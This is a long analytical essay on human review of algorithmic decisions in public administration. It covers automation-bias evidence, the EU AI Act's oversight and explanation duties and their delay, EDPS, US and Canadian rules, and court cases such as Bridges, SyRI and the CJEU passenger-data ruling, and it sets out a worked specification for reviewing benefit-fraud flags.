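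From June 2017, the risk tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement no longer recommended release, which made it a harder test of human review. The people being assessed had not suddenly become more dangerous, so officers who judged cases as before should have overridden the tool far more often. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to reject a recommendation to detain, and their supervisors offset this increase by overruling more of their decisions to release.

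This is probably the clearest field example here of people accepting a system's bad advice, but trust in the software may not be the reason. The leaders of the officers' agency wanted more detention, and officers who agreed with the tool may have been following the new policy. Either way, the human check did little to help detainees whom the old tool would have recommended for release.

### Experiments on automation bias

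Researchers can test whether officials notice when advice conflicts with other evidence. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three such experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

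Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The same was true of 1,345 civil servants in the third study. This is good evidence that people don't defer to computers merely because they are computers. It is weaker evidence that they review advice well, because someone who relies too much on every adviser would also follow the algorithm and the expert equally.

*'Just like I thought'* reports another experiment, in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. An officer who judges recommendations this way may reject a bad one that looks odd, but will also reject a good one that contradicts a prejudice and accept a bad one that confirms it. The finding suggests that officers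 might doubt a face-match alert less if they already thought the person looked suspicious, though the experiment did not test this.

### Overrides that follow a pattern

When people follow advice selectively, some groups can be affected more than others. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second study, citizens were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

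The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from other citizens in training or caution. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations or show how long any greater alertness would last.

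In Kentucky courts, judges differed in how closely they followed an algorithm's bail recommendations. Albright found that, as a result, recommendations of leniency widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Checking the algorithm alone would have missed this, because the gap widened through the judges' responses to its recommendations.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the racial gap in sentencing widened statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. The gap widened in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

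In Dane County, an early analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, suggested that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. It found no substantial effect on racial differences. These findings came from preliminary data, but they suggest that a tool can change how a judge treats two groups while leaving the overall results much the same.

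### What makes review better

The best evidence concerns whether reviewers benefit from information the tool lacks, and it is mixed. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information available to the original tool. The accurate judges outperformed their imitation, so their extra information was probably helping. The inaccurate judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information added noise to their decisions. The researchers did not assign information to judges at random, and the accurate judges may differ in other ways. For example, they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

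Angelova and colleagues describe an experiment in which algorithmic predictions helped radiologists make more correct decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. Reviewers with nothing to check the output against, like HMRC's temporary staff, are in an even worse position. Reviewers seem to need extra information to review well, but they also have to know which parts of it matter.

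There is less direct evidence for having reviewers form a view before they see the score. The Dane County judge was about as accurate without the recommendation as with it, which suggests that a court there would have lost little by withholding it at first. But the trial only compared decisions made with the recommendation to decisions made without it, and didn't test having the judge decide provisionally before seeing it. DWP hides the score from staff who review benefit advances, so its practice doesn't show what they would do with the score if they saw it later.

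More time should help, but none of these court studies varied the time available. In the mid-Atlantic city, accurate and inaccurate judges worked in the same system of very short hearings, so time alone is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy. All of them might still have done better with more time.

Feedback is promising in principle, but the feedback bail judges naturally receive is lopsided, because they learn when someone they released commits a violent crime but not when someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Such feedback can make decisions worse, as the less accurate judges' reaction to a single alarming case shows. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which factors deserve attention, such as a defendant's financial resources when setting money bail, but they did not test this.

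A fraud team could give its reviewers much better feedback by reinvestigating a random sample of both confirmed and rejected flags, then telling each reviewer which ones they wrongly confirmed and which they wrongly rejected.

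## What effective human oversight requires

A requirement that a human make the decision is hard for an inspector to check, because an agency can always point to an employee who pressed the button. An inspector can more easily check whether that employee had the claimant's payroll record on screen, could reject the system's flag without asking a manager, and noticed the wrong flags that a supervisor had added to the queue as a test. Lawmakers and regulators have started to break human oversight into duties like these. Most of them concern the conditions for a good review, and few concern whether the review catches mistakes.

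### The AI Act's duties on makers and users

The EU's AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk systems between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is running. The provider must also enable the people who do the overseeing to:

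- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- intervene in the system or bring it to a safe stop.

A fraud tool that let officers confirm a flag but never reject one would clearly breach Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The duty on automation bias is harder to breach, since a provider might try to meet it with a warning on the login screen. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it requires that reviewers have oversight abilities, such as overriding the system, only "as appropriate and proportionate".

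*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft law put little emphasis on what overseers had to do. The final Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that employ the overseers. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A public authority can't use a system that the Act lists as high-risk if it is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them, although the police follow separate rules on notice.

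Article 26 doesn't mention time for review. "Support" might include it, but deployers remain free to organise their own resources, so an agency could give a competent officer with full authority three minutes per flag. Six months of logs may also be too little, because a dispute over a benefit can last longer. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that deployers often think the vendor is responsible for complying with Article 26 and lack evidence of how they use and monitor their systems.

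### Explaining a decision that a person took

The GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision depends on showing that the decision was solely automated, but Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require this. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the right applies when the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant can therefore ask how the system's score affected the decision to stop a payment, even if an officer made that decision after a careful review.

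The consumer organisation BEUC wants these explanations to be good enough for people to challenge the decision (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). The wording may not guarantee that. An explanation such as "The model rated your claim as high-risk and an officer confirmed it" describes the system's role but gives the claimant nothing to rebut. A court could demand more, as the CJEU did in the Austrian mobile phone case.

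According to an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. The second reason is weak for benefit claimants, because agencies usually maintain that an officer made the decision. If that is true, Article 86 applies and the GDPR right doesn't.

### The delay to December 2027

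Providers' and deployers' duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for these uses, which include decisions on public benefits. This amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

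The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the article appears to apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants exists only if a system is high-risk, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It is therefore uncertain whether a claimant can use Article 86 before December 2027.

Agencies that already have a system get longer to comply. The Act generally applies to a system that was on the market or in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The preamble extends this grace period to later copies of the same model. A benefits agency could apparently install a fraud tool in 2028 that another agency had first used in 2026, and run it unchanged until August 2030 without meeting the new duties.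 The amendment also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. Organisations now only have to take measures that support staff learning.

Legislators agreed to the delay because technical standards, guidance and national regulators were all late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the law's main provisions. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks the delay benefits both providers and deployers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for not reducing regulation enough, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the demands on high-risk systems remain and Brussels has only bought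 time.

The legislators' reason is convincing for a provider that needs an agreed method of testing accuracy, but much less so for Article 26, because an agency doesn't need a European standard to train its officers and let them reject a flag.

### False assumptions about reviewers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers flawed. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. A benefits system should do this when a claimant's income records contradict each other, but it will only do so if somebody has built in that step.

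Reviewers who are allowed to overrule an algorithm may still be unable to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and had no clear guidance on when to intervene. In some offices, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

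In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could in theory stop a wrong debt notice, but their managers set targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, so more training would probably have changed little. The scheme lacked what EDPS calls "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. EDPS holds organisations responsible for creating this commitment.

EDPS is also wary of explanations as a remedy, citing an experiment in which clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. It warns that an organisation may test a system less thoroughly if it expects reviewers to catch errors.

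The EDPS calls a reoffending tool used by Durham police a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendations. This is one of its weaker examples, since the officers may have agreed with those recommendations. The EDPS is more careful about a Spanish domestic violence tool. Police followed 95 percent of that tool's recommendations, and the EDPS concludes only that this raises questions about how independent their judgment was.

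### Presuming that the machine decides

Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to apply a "presumption of automation by default", treating the system as if it were operating on its own and arranging oversight to match. The EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law, so the presumption would not make a decision solely automated under Article 22. It would be useful because a manager could no longer count the officer who confirms flags as the safeguard, and would have to add another, such as an independent audit or a redesigned screen.

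It is hard to know when reliance is heavy. Unless an agency has measured it, as researchers did in Dane County, it would do better to presume that its decisions are automated, because being wrong would mean some unnecessary checking.

EDPS suggests these measures. Training should include real examples of the system's failures, a practice that research has found to reduce automation bias, and should tell reviewers which kind of error does more harm. Reviewers need enough time and must be able to override the system without fear for their jobs. Where a task isn't urgent, they can record their own judgment before they see the output. Outside auditors should check how much staff rely on the system.

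A second reviewer can also help, depending on how the two work. Suppose each misses 20 percent of wrong flags. If they judge separately and their errors are independent, only 4 percent get past both. But if both lack the payroll record that would expose the mistake, they miss the same flags and the second reviewer catches nothing more. The EDPS prefers parallel review, where neither reviewer knows the other's answer, for fast and safety-critical work, and sequential review where there is time for reflection. The AI Act requires two people to check some biometric matches.

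People find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. To keep screeners alert, airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them. A fraud team could similarly plant test flags among the real ones and immediately tell reviewers whether they judged them correctly.

EDPS accepts that agencies with many cases may have to review only a sample, but points out that this review usually comes after the harm and that people outside the sample may get no remedy. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

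### The American minimum practices

The White House memorandum M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for federal agencies that use high-impact AI. Agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for poor performance and harm, train and assess its operators, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. They must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

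An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency has to report the waiver to the White House budget office and publish a summary.

Two of these practices go further than the AI Act. Assessing operators comes closer to measuring whether they can do the job than the Act's duty to appoint competent people. The practices also include an appeal, while the Act offers only an explanation. The waiver is the weak point, because many agencies could describe stopping fraud as a critical operation, and reviewing every flag will always slow it down. The official who decides whether that impediment is acceptable works for the agency that wants the system.

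### A duty to know whether the tool works

British claimants lose the special safeguards for automated decisions once a person has been meaningfully involved, however strongly AI influenced the result. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty in English law fills part of this gap. (Samiul Huq is not Aziz Huq, who proposed the right to a well-calibrated machine decision.)

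The duty comes from a dispute over schools in the 1970s. A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for them. The education minister thought the plan was unreasonable, particularly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to drop it. The minister lost in court. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

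On Samiul Huq's reading, an official who relies on AI has to inquire into the tool as well as the case. If the tool's output materially influences the decision, the authority needs to know whether the tool is suitable and reliable, and the more it relies on the tool, the more it needs to know. A reliable source can still be unsuitable for a particular purpose, as when an airline's passenger list accurately records bookings but is used to establish where a parent lives. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the origin and quality of key data inputs.

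Courts enforce this duty lightly. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. It is not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. A later judgment added that having the relevant information is more important when an authority has wide discretion.

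Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough for AI. Samiul Huq reports that Craig wants a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard can cope, because once an authority relies substantially on a tool, information about the tool's reliability may become so central that deciding without that information is irrational.

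The two views would probably lead to different results if an agency had only obtained an accuracy figure from the supplier and tested nothing itself. Under the existing standard, a judge might well accept that. Under Craig's approach, the judge could ask whether the figure held for this agency's claimants. This would protect claimants better, but it would draw judges into technical disputes that they are not well equipped to settle.

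Neither version deals well with an agency that asks the right questions and ignores the answers. An agency that learns one flag in five is wrong and keeps stopping payments has still made its inquiry, so the claimant needs different grounds. Zerilli and colleagues warn in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials who trust a tool blindly may be unlawfully giving up their discretion. Equality law can also be stricter about an agency's ignorance of a tool's flaws. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, South Wales Police lost a facial recognition case in 2020 partly because the force had not taken all reasonable steps to check whether the training data were biased.

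Somebody has to go to court to rely on any of these grounds, and few people will do that over £27 a week. Parliament's human rights committee concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law on AI is "patchy and confused", and that some people harmed by AI will get no redress.

### A specification for the fraud flag

An agency has to work out many of the details of the duties above for itself. The specification below applies them to the invented benefits agency whose model flags 160 claims a day.

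| Item | What the agency does | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Appoints trained officers who can reject a flag alone and have no target for stopping payments | Staff who lack the power or the incentive to disagree |
| Evidence | Shows the whole claim and independent records, such as payroll data, before any decision | Officers with nothing to check the flag against |
| Reliability | Gives officers up-to-date error rates for each type of flag | Reliance on a tool that nobody has examined |
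| Order | Reveals the score only after the officer has recorded a provisional view | A score that shapes how the officer reads the file |
| Time | Allows an average of ten minutes per case | Approval without judgment |
| Log | Records what the officer saw and when, the model version, both views and the reasons | An agency that can prove a click but not a review |
| Test cases | Plants old cases with known answers | Inattention that an override rate conceals |
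| Unflagged claims | Sends a random sample through the same queue | Fraud that the model misses, and groups that it flags too often |
| Notice | Writes before suspending, names the record in question and says what would settle it | Harm that comes before the claimant can answer |
| Silence | Has an officer try another form of contact and judge the file before closing a claim | Refusal by default |
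| Appeal | Gives the case to a different officer, who can restore the payment and arrears at once | Officers who defend their own mistakes |

If the agency adds 16 test cases and 16 unflagged claims to the 160 flags, the daily total is 192 cases, which is a full day's work for four officers at ten minutes per case. Covering breaks and holidays would require more officers. An agency that can't afford this staffing should raise the model's threshold so that it flags fewer claims. If it shortened the reviews instead, officers would go back to clicking through cases without properly reviewing them.

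Half of the 16 test cases should be old flags that proved wrong, and half old flags that proved right. Over 20 working days, each officer would then see 40 of each. An officer who confirms everything will catch none of the 40 wrong flags. The agency also needs the right flags because an officer who rejects everything will catch all 40 wrong ones, but will reject the 40 right ones too. The agency has to remove the test cases before any letter goes out. The test shows only whether officers recognise mistakes that somebody has already recognised.

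The random claims stop officers from assuming that every case in the queue is suspicious, much as DWP's control group does for benefit advances. They also give the agency about 4,000 unflagged claims a year to learn from. If 1 percent of these were fraudulent and a full investigation could detect the fraud, the agency would expect to find about 40 cases, enough to estimate the true rate at roughly 0.7 to 1.3 percent. Ten minutes is too short for a full investigation, so a separate auditor would have to examine the sample in more depth. The auditor should also compare groups. DWP's own analyses of its advances model found significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

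This auditor also needs the power to halt the model and a rule, written in advance, for when to do so. For example, the agency might stop acting on new flags if more than a tenth of the confirmed flags in a week's sample prove wrong. Without such a rule, someone can always find a reason to wait for another week of data.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, offers a useful test for the log. Could the organisation show, six months later, what the reviewer saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and whether intervention was possible? The agency should keep these records until the deadline for appeals has passed, even if the law allows it to delete them earlier.

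Notice before suspension is the safeguard agencies are most likely to resist, because it means continuing to pay some people who are not entitled. About 9,000 of the 23,794 Child Benefit claimants had made fraudulent or incorrect claims. Paying each of them for one child for another month would have cost around £1.1 million at 2026-27 rates, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. With notice, some 14,000 eligible families would have kept their payments while they looked for proof.

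That would be a poor trade-off if a flag pointed to an organised gang that could empty an account overnight. The agency could then stop the payment at once, provided that an officer had seen evidence beyond the score and a second officer reviewed the suspension within, say, two working days.

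## Proportionality: whether to use the system at all, and with what safeguards

An agency could meet every item in the specification for the fraud flag and still be running a system it should not use. Suppose the invented benefits agency collects every claimant's bank transactions to look for undeclared savings. Even if its officers review each flag carefully and rarely stop a payment by mistake, the agency has searched every claimant's spending before they see the first flag, including the spending of people who declared all their savings.

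Courts use the *proportionality* test to decide whether the state can justify intruding on people's rights in this way. The wording varies, but the steps are broadly these:

1. Legal basis and aim: the law must permit the intrusion and limit officials' discretion, and the intrusion must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud.
2. Suitability: the intrusion must help to achieve that aim.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim acceptably well.
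4. Balance: the benefit must be worth the cost to the people affected.

The agency's plan is probably suitable, because bank records reveal savings. It might fail the necessity test, since the agency could instead request bank records only for claimants whose tax records show undeclared interest. Reviewing the flags more carefully would not fix this, because the agency would still search as many people's records.

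### Who can go on a watchlist

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, as part of a trial. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that the cameras had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, once in a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He lost in the High Court. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal largely reversed that result because the force lacked an adequate legal basis and had not properly investigated whether its software was biased.

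Both sides accepted that a more intrusive activity needs a more precise law. The judges placed facial recognition between two earlier cases, one about police records of a man's attendance at protests and the other about stored fingerprints and DNA. Police have long watched and photographed people in public, but these cameras fed sensitive biometric data into an automated system, and nearly everyone they scanned was of no interest to the police.

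The force's rules left too much to individual officers. Its watchlists could include "persons where intelligence is required", a category that could cover anyone who interested the police. The rules also did not limit where officers could put the cameras. One document mentioned concerts, sporting events and indoor arenas, but only as places where the force had already used the cameras. The judges noted that officers did not need reasonable grounds to expect people on the watchlist to be at a location where they used the cameras.

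An officer compared the person's face with the watchlist photo before anyone approached them. That check could catch a wrong match, but it could not fix problems with the legal basis, because an officer can see that a face matches a photo without knowing whether the photo should be on the watchlist.

The High Court had also treated the officer's check as a "failsafe" against biased software. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because people make mistakes too when they identify strangers. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies might lead to discrimination, and a force cannot learn whether its software is biased by checking individual matches.

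A police officer had tried to test whether the software was racially biased by analysing 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He saw no sign of bias because 98.5 percent of the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European". But he did not know the race of the people who had walked past without setting off an alert. About 205 of the false alerts concerned white people and three concerned others. If 20,500 white people and 100 others had passed the cameras, the false-alert rates would have been 1 percent and 3 percent. Nobody could count the passers-by, because the system deleted their data at once to protect their privacy. The judges found that the force had never satisfied itself that the software was unbiased, but they did not find that it was biased.

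Bridges lost on proportionality itself. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, since the system would have scanned his face and deleted the data almost instantly. Other passers-by were in the same position, but the judges thought a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many people experience it.

This reasoning makes it hard to challenge mass scanning one deployment at a time. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, but a court considering a single deployment would always find a small intrusion. The judges did accept that a court might consider the effect on everyone if somebody challenged a general policy.

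### What happens when targets are rare

Even with a clear legal basis, a system is suitable only if its alerts help officials find the right people. That depends on both how accurate the software is and how rare those people are.

Suppose an agency screens one million people, of whom 100 are real targets. The system detects 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It finds 90 targets, misses ten, and wrongly flags about 10,000 other people. Fewer than one in a hundred alerts identifies a real target, even though a vendor could truthfully call the system 99 percent accurate.

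The table shows how the result changes if the false-positive rate falls or if targets are more common. It assumes that the system still detects 90 percent of targets, although a stricter threshold usually causes the system to miss more of them.

| Targets among one million people | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
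| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

The system in the top row helps officials decide where to look, because about one in 112 of the people it flags is a target, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone screened. But an alert is very weak evidence against any particular person, and nobody should lose a payment or miss a flight because of an alert alone.

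Reviewing the alerts also takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, the 10,089 alerts would take one officer 210 working days. If the million people were a single day's travellers, the agency would need more than 200 officers. At three minutes per alert, it would still need 63.

Each officer would review 48 alerts a day and see a real one about once every two or three days. An officer who rejected every alert without reading it would be right 99 percent of the time, so the risk is that reviewers stop taking alerts seriously. Even if they caught every target and wrongly confirmed only 1 percent of the false alerts, the confirmed alerts would include 90 targets and 100 innocent people.

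Facial recognition can avoid this problem if false alerts are rare enough. The Metropolitan Police counted twelve false alerts from more than three million faces, or about four per million. An agency can also improve its results and reduce the intrusion by screening a narrower group in which targets are more common.

### A manual check of every match

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the results found that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of six of the people it identified.

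A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it in 2022. Unlike the judges in Bridges, the court gave weight to the number of people affected. It found a serious intrusion because the surveillance was continuous and covered every passenger, suspected or not. It still upheld the directive, after interpreting it narrowly.

The judges accepted that the errors limited the scheme's usefulness, but they did not think this made it unsuitable, since it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. However, they held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the manual check working properly. Human review can therefore help an error-prone system pass the suitability test by making its results usable.

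Review could not make the scheme necessary, because it did not limit whose data the units collected or what they compared it with. The judges therefore restricted the screening itself. The directive let units compare passengers with "relevant databases", which might have included files that intelligence agencies kept for other purposes. The judges allowed only databases of people or objects that the authorities were looking for or had issued an alert about. They also required the crimes to have an objective link with air travel. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a country must also face a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable, before it can extend the scheme to flights within the EU generally.

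The judges require a member of the unit's staff to review each match manually before sending it to the police or another authority. The unit must not pass on a match if the review does not reveal grounds for reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to think the result is discriminatory. Staff need clear, objective criteria for their reviews, and the unit must keep records so that others can check whether it acted lawfully. The authority that receives a match must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's result.

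A passenger must also be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. But the authorities do not necessarily have to reveal the actual criteria while still handling the case.

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU held that this rules out machine learning systems that can change their criteria, or the criteria's weights, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the reviewer cannot check the match properly and the passenger cannot challenge it. The judgment, like the French constitutional court's 2018 ruling, seems to allow a model that does not change after training, provided that the unit's staff can explain each match.

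### A fraud system that nobody could examine

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit and tax fraud. Public bodies pooled their records, and software compared them with a risk model. If someone scored above a cut-off, the social affairs ministry could issue a "risk report" marking that person as worth investigating. A coalition of civil society groups sued the state.

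The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) accepted most of the government's case. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, since undisputed estimates put welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had not produced results, but the judges did not require the state to prove in advance that the system was effective. They left open whether the legislation was clear enough to provide a legal basis.

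The court found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance between its purpose and its intrusion on privacy. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing, and the judges could hardly think of any personal data it excluded. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court. The state had no duty to tell people that the software had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed, although the register could hold a report for two years. Anyone who learned of a report would have struggled to defend themselves against it.

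The secrecy also made it impossible to check for discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the model linked fraud with low income or an immigrant background. Government analysts checked for false positives before issuing a report, but the judges considered this insufficient because how the analysts made the final selection was also secret.

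The state argued that fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators, which is a reasonable concern but does not justify hiding the model from everyone. An independent body could have examined the model in confidence and checked whether each project needed the data it requested. The judges noted that the law provided no such review in advance, and their ruling allowed for other safeguards to compensate for some secrecy. They also accepted that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves, and distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which agencies had compared limited sets of data using objective criteria.

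The claimants also argued that a risk report was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Hague District Court did not need to decide this, because it found that a report significantly affected people's private lives whether or not an official later made the decision. An agency that leaves the final decision to an official may therefore fall outside Article 22, but its use of the system must still be proportionate. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

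### Canada's four levels

Systems that pass the test do not all need the same safeguards. A wrong decision about a parking permit is easier to correct than a wrong deportation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* therefore sorts systems into four levels by how serious and lasting their effects are likely to be. The table lists some of the requirements in the 2023 version.

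| Level | Likely effects | Who can decide | Staff training | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system alone | Written documentation | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must take the final decision | Documentation and a completed course | The department's deputy head |
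| IV | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person must take the final decision | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The secretariat planned to publish a revised directive in late spring 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) still uses the four levels and requires outside experts to review systems at levels II, III and IV. At levels II and III, a department must consult at least one.

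A department finds a system's level by completing a questionnaire about its design, data, type of decision and likely impact. The answers produce a percentage score, and each range of scores corresponds to a level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* states that implementing the required safeguards does not change the level. A department therefore cannot justify a lower level for a dangerous system by arguing that careful officers will review its output.

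The boundary between levels II and III matters most, because it determines whether a person has to make the final decision. Suppose a Canadian department wanted to run the Child Benefit match of August 2025. It could argue for level II because it would restore payments and pay the arrears within months. A family that had borrowed money to cover its rent might argue for level III because the harm was much harder to reverse.

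The department answers the questions itself and has an incentive to keep the score low. A lower level means less training and fewer approvals, and below level III the department does not need a human decision-maker. An official may also underestimate the harm in good faith, because they have never had to live on the benefit in question.

Defenders of the scheme can reply that the department must publish its results, so outsiders can dispute them. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the questions also have fixed weights, which leaves less room for judgment than a free-form report. The expert reviews are a further check, and the department must publish at least a summary of the findings.

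That reply works less well at level I, where the directive requires no expert review. A department that wrongly scores its system at level I also avoids review by the people most likely to notice the mistake. At the higher levels, the department chooses its own reviewers. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed requiring departments to approve their results as well as complete and publish them. Approval within the same department would not remove the conflict of interest. It would help more if an outside body rescored a random sample of systems, including some at level I.

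The levels also do not determine whether a department should use a system. No score rules a system out, although the Treasury Board can refuse to approve one at level IV. A department could complete the questionnaire honestly for a system like SyRI and receive a list of safeguards, when the right answer might be to collect far less data.

### Fixed categories and individual cases

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by their purpose and sets oversight duties by category. One objection is that proportionality depends on details that a category leaves out, such as how rare targets are. In the base-rate table, 48 percent of the same software's alerts are right when one person in 100 is a target, but fewer than 1 percent are right when one in 10,000 is, and a list of uses would treat both cases the same way.

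The two British benefit systems suggest that the Act's categories may not match the hardship a system causes. If the Act applied in the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions' model for benefit advances would probably be high-risk, although a flag usually delays a payment by about a day. The Child Benefit match caused far more hardship, but might not count as AI under the Act.

The Act does not replace the proportionality test. A system can comply with every duty for high-risk AI and still be unlawful under data protection or human rights law. The practical danger is that an agency that has spent a year assembling its compliance file may feel it has already settled whether it should use the system.

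Fixed categories also have advantages over a case-by-case test. A supplier can check a list before building anything, but a court's ruling is harder to predict. In Bridges, the High Court and the Court of Appeal reached different results on the same facts. Courts also usually act late. The court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation only after it had been in force for six years and someone had found the money and evidence to sue. The categories are therefore useful as a minimum, provided that agencies still work through the proportionality test for each use.

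The best time to assess proportionality is before the first deployment, when the plan is still easy to change. An agency can estimate how many true and false alerts to expect, decide whose data it can leave out, and decide what result would make it stop using the system. It cannot put this off by calling the project a trial. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal thought that a trial, if anything, made it more important for the police to find out whether their software was biased.

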